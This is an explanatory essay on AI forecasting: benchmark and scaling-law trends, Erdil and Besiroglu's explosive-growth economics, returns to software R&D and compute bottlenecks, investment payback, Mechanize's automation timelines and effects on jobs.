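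AI has also improved quickly at software, and by late 2026 the best models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028, where it corresponded to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. If that is right, before 2030 models will be able to complete the weeks-long and months-long tasks that Besiroglu had in mind.

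Progress on benchmarks may not carry over to everyday professional work. Epoch AI warned in *AI in 2030* that existing benchmarks may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI. The models of 2025 could skim long documents much faster than a person but struggled to use them on hard problems, and they did not reliably apply reasoning steps that come naturally to people. They also had trouble acting on their own in the real world, and Epoch could not say which of these weaknesses would be gone by 2030. Ho and colleagues add that benchmarks often lack realism, cover only part of the work that has economic value, and often test models under conditions that differ from actual use. A single score can also hide differences between models. Several of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images.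 These gaps fit Besiroglu's expectation that jobs would lag behind benchmarks, and they are a reason to distrust forecasts based only on benchmarks.

### Does lower loss mean more ability?

Scaling laws predict loss, and Ord finds the predicted improvements unimpressive. Halving the remaining error takes about a million times more compute. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase cuts the error by 37%, and the 70-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 cut it by only 19%. Yet Ord writes that GPT-3 "felt worlds away from GPT-2", and GPT-4 was another clear improvement after a further 70-fold increase. Ord concludes that ability, as users experience it, has scaled quite well with compute, but that nobody knows the relationship between the two.

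Pretraining loss and capability are only loosely related. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Kaplan similarly says that, for Anthropic's models, loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning.

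Pretraining loss can leave out much of the improvement in AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in OpenAI's figures, this loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time, almost entirely because of reasoning and other training after pretraining. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

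Epoch can partly avoid the problem by relating compute directly to benchmark scores, without going through loss. Returns still diminish, since each extra 0.39 units of capability takes ten times as much compute if nothing else improves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and scored 0.49 units higher. That is slightly more than compute alone would predict, so two years of better algorithms can explain very little of the gain. Ord recounts press reports that OpenAI was disappointed, and he took this as a sign that the scaling of pretraining had already faltered by 2024.

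### When the line bends

Progress in pretraining then sped up again. Cotra and Denain analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, it falls as much in six months as it previously did in three and a half years.

Progress has become faster than the earlier trend, but this may not last. If gw is right that OpenAI was making up for two stalled years, the long-run trend is steeper than the old line and flatter than the new one. Ord says the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself calls the sample of unseen data small, and that it changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series. Progress on OpenAI's code also may not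 carry over to other kinds of text.

The trend in benchmark scores had changed earlier. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their capability scores, and the best fit had the leading models improving almost twice as fast after April 2024. Their method is prone to false alarms, and in simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Someone who had extended the capability trend in September 2024, a month before Docker's interview with Besiroglu came out, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

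It is less clear whether progress will keep accelerating. A recent LessWrong comment by nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looks at the leading companies separately. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which looks like the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at different times and gives no reason to expect another doubling.

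The case for extrapolating anyway rests largely on past experience. Erdil's example in *Epoch After Hours* is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In the 1960s, it wasn't obvious that this growth would continue for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the trend to predict that consumer hardware would match the computing power of the human visual cortex between 2010 and 2020. People have often had good reasons to expect such trends to end, but the trends have often continued. Erdil admits he has no good explanation for this.

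Besiroglu expects the pace of algorithmic progress to stay within a factor of two of its trend, because most innovations are small and average out over a year. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against this, since two large changes accounted for most of the gains they could trace. If progress depends on rare ideas, a decade of smooth progress is weaker evidence that the next will be smooth. Trends also look more reliable than they are because people remember the ones that lasted.

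According to Erdil, even Moore's law held in its simple form only until about 2006, and whether it has continued since then depends on how one adjusts the measure. Similarly, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved for almost three years, but its models kept getting better because the company had found another way to use compute. Extrapolating AI capability to 2030 assumes that developers will find a substitute each time one source of progress runs out. They have done so once since 2024, but no scaling law predicts that they will do so again.

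## Would such AI automate work and repay the investment?

Much of the spending on AI depends on revenue that companies expect but don't yet have. Docker and Besiroglu discussed this gap in 2024, and *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) still includes whether AI is a bubble among them.

In August 2024, Epoch AI argued that the investment could pay off because the market for labour is so large. Employers worldwide pay workers about $60 trillion a year. If AI could replace most workers, capturing even a small part of that sum would justify investing trillions of dollars. For example, if investors put $3 trillion into chips and data centres that wear out in five years, and wanted a return of 10% a year, they would need about $900 billion a year after running costs, which is 1.5% of the world's pay.

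But $60 trillion is what employers pay people, and they may pay much less for AI. If several companies sell equally good AI workers, competition will push the price towards the cost of running them, and customers will keep most of the savings. The argument also assumes AI that can replace people, so an investor can't use it to judge how likely such AI is or how long it will take to develop.

Epoch suggested some early signs that could convince investors, including a model like GPT-5 earning over $20 billion in its first year and AI that could work independently in the background. The revenue is hard to check from outside because OpenAI's subscriptions cover several models. It is also a low threshold, since even if running the model cost nothing, $20 billion would pay for only a tenth of the $200 billion cluster Epoch expects for the largest training run of 2030.

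Besiroglu later set a much higher revenue threshold for changing his own mind. In April 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI reaching $100 billion in revenue seemed fairly likely and would not greatly change his view of how soon AI could automate work, but that $500 billion would. If a company earning $20 billion a year tripled its revenue annually, matching the growth in OpenAI's spending on compute, it would pass $500 billion in about three years. So either the growth in spending slows within a few years, or AI companies earn enough to make Besiroglu expect automation sooner.

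### From automated labour to explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain why replacing labour could affect the economy more than electricity or computers did. A company can use its profits to buy more machines, but an economy cannot use its output to make more workers. If AI can do the work of people, the economy can use its output to add AI workers, who then produce more output. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count.

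Their main model has the following production function:

Y = A × K^d

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is everything the economy can accumulate, now including AI workers. The exponent d measures how output responds when K grows. Technology also improves with research, and the returns to research, r, measure by how many percent A eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates when:

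d + r > 1

If a second set of factories and workers produces as much as the first, d is 1. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated r at 0.32 for the US economy. With these values, doubling the inputs to production and research eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Even if scarce land or energy lowered d, growth would accelerate as long as d stayed above 0.68.

Besiroglu's later work shows that Bloom's estimate has a weak basis. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Estimating Idea Production* and got an r of about 0.25. They also couldn't rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on US productivity (p = 0.13). Research effort and productivity both rose steadily after 1948, so the 66 years of data contain about as much information on their separate effects as three independent observations.

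Erdil and Besiroglu have another argument that doesn't rely on research. With technology fixed, they calculate that growth can exceed 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than about:

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 1e15 FLOP/s, which cost around $15,000 a year at the hardware prices they used. The economy would then need to save 20% of its output, which many countries have done. If the brain performs 1e16 FLOP/s, which is also plausible, an AI worker costs ten times as much and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference in cost would delay this kind of growth by roughly eight years.

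Output could also rise sharply before AI can do everything. If AI did most tasks almost for free, people would move to the remaining fraction, f. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the whole economy. If f is 10% and the tasks complement each other moderately, output rises 100-fold. If f is 25% and they complement each other more strongly, output rises eightfold. Whether this counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. At 30% a year, an eightfold rise takes about eight years and a 100-fold rise takes about 18. The calculation also assumes almost unlimited AI labour, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in existence at the time could run at most 100 million AI workers.

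### Bottlenecks and regulation

Some inputs may run short before growth becomes explosive. Since the agricultural era, growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude and then met one new bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth. From this record alone, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up a further tenfold. They lower that estimate after looking at specific resources. People have built on only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and sunlight could supply about a thousand times the energy people use. Factories take time to build, but without AI, China's economy has grown by as much as 15% in a single year, which is half the rate that explosive growth requires.

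AI may also take over tasks so gradually that annual growth never reaches 30%. Robots, for instance, may need far more compute and data than office software. If output rose 100-fold over 40 years, growth would average about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition, and that most of the growth would come near the end, because the few essential tasks people still do would limit output until the last of them is automated.

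Governments could restrict large training runs, or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would be hard to keep in place for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be huge and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers took them out anyway and Parliament eventually gave up. Unlike spinning machines, the largest training runs need a data centre with its own power station, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that their size should make limits on them enforceable for some time.

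Erdil and Besiroglu think each of the nine objections they consider is unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Taking the objections together, they judge such growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Because the forecast runs to 2100, it could come true too late to help someone paying for a data centre in 2030.

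### Can AI research speed itself up?

Automated AI research could bring all of this forward. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a small model to ask whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The software level A grows at this rate:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to software efficiency, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ/β, the returns to software R&D, exceeds 1, and gradually slows if the ratio is below 1.

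Erdil and colleagues estimated this ratio for five kinds of software:

| Software | λ/β | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate is the most reliable because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine, record every improvement and the number of tests they run each day. For the other four, the team had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of the people publishing on each subject. A common shortcut, dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, would have given 2.4 for chess, almost three times the better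 estimate. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of AI and the economy, uses 1.25 by default and allows for wide uncertainty.

Values slightly above and slightly below 1 lead to very different futures. With the chess estimates, each doubling of software efficiency slows progress by about 6%. With the central estimates for computer vision, each doubling takes about a quarter less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take only four times as long as the first. Real software would hit some limit well before that.

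The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have far more ideas than they could test. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of the contribution to research and labour for one third. By its figures for AI laboratories, the returns are close to 1 when compute and labour grow together, but only about 0.3 when labour alone grows.

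Good ideas might partly make up for a lack of chips, since careful researchers can learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and anything above 1 means labour can replace compute fairly easily. But experiments have to grow as the leading models grow. When they allowed for this, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

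They had only 27 observations and don't know which version is right. They also assumed that companies always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Theory has not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human researchers but leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to later work.

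More recently, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers at AI companies about how much AI helps them suggest a productivity increase of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising. The calculation is rough, and a model that is very good at optimising code may still help little with the rest of research.

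AI progress can also reinforce itself through revenue. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which train better models. This already happens within individual AI companies. This loop is slower than a software loop because someone has to build the data centres, but it gets around the shortage of compute for experiments.

### Mechanize and the date of full automation

Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz describes this as a pivot away from their work at an AI safety organisation and reports that many people were unhappy about it, especially those who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone.

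The founders reject much of the thinking behind this criticism. According to Patel, they think the usual framing of AI alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, is wrong. Besiroglu told Patel that "intelligence explosion" is about as useful a name for what is coming as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Besiroglu expects smarter AI to be one of many changes that together speed up growth.

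The founders now have a financial interest in people believing that AI will automate work, as does Patel, who disclosed an investment in Mechanize. But Erdil and Besiroglu published their growth argument two years before they started the company, and their dates for full automation were unusually late for people raising money to bring it about. Erdil told Patel in April 2025 that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu suggested taking five years, or 20%, off Erdil's forecast, which gives roughly 2040.

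Besiroglu reached such a late date by counting past breakthroughs. Over the previous ten years, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained about one major new ability for every three: playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning and writing code. Besiroglu thought it might still lack several others, such as the ability to stay on course through very long tasks and to act independently. Compute could grow by perhaps another three or four orders of magnitude before it took up a substantial share of the world's output. At the old rate, that is enough for one more ability. The count depends on what qualifies as a major ability, though, so it explains Besiroglu's caution better than it supports a particular date.

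Patel objected that recent breakthroughs, such as turning a text predictor into a chatbot or teaching it to reason, took only around 1% more compute. Besiroglu replied that these steps look easy only in hindsight. In 2015, someone who wanted to build a reasoning model would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and years of improvements in efficiency. Erdil added that people underestimate how much jobs involve. AI that can book flights and hotels would not replace travel agents, who spend most of their time on other things.

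Some of this caution now looks excessive. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind substantially if AI could download an unfamiliar video game and play it to the end. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that in November 2026 Erdil expected AI to beat any game on the online store Steam within a year. Erdil also expected it to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for full automation had moved from 2045 to 2040 in 19 months, and the shift is larger if the new date includes physical work. In April 2025, Patel had introduced both founders as people who didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil now gives a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the chance above 50%.

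Forecasts also vary with the milestone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that, in an earlier Epoch podcast, Erdil expected US economic growth to pass 5% a year only around 2055 to 2060, while Matthew Barnett, then also at Epoch, expected it between 2035 and 2040. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* attributes the gap partly to disagreement over whether practical skills such as common sense will remain hard for AI.

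If full automation arrives in 2040, it will be too late to repay investors for the clusters of 2030, because chips that last five years will no longer be in use. Investors would have to earn their money back in the early 2030s from AI that does parts of people's jobs, and the $60 trillion argument is little help in estimating how much employers will pay for that.

### What happens to jobs

Economists and AI companies disagree about how AI will affect employment partly because they disagree about how fast it will automate work. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the debate to when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. It counts Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the "alarmed", and the investor Marc Andreessen among the "excited". Its "patient" group includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer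 scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Because the outlook is uncertain, Carnegie recommends collecting better data and trying out wage insurance and training programmes.

Automation may be slow because organisations change more slowly than technology. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published by the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that restructuring work around AI will take decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents early. If so, both job losses and the revenue investors are counting on may lag far behind what AI can do.

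Explosive growth doesn't require mass unemployment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example of an eightfold rise in output, AI takes over three quarters of tasks and everyone moves to the remaining quarter. But for growth to reach 30% a year, workers would have to make that move within about eight years. If retraining workers and reorganising companies took decades, the same automation would bring slower growth, and many people could be out of work in the meantime.
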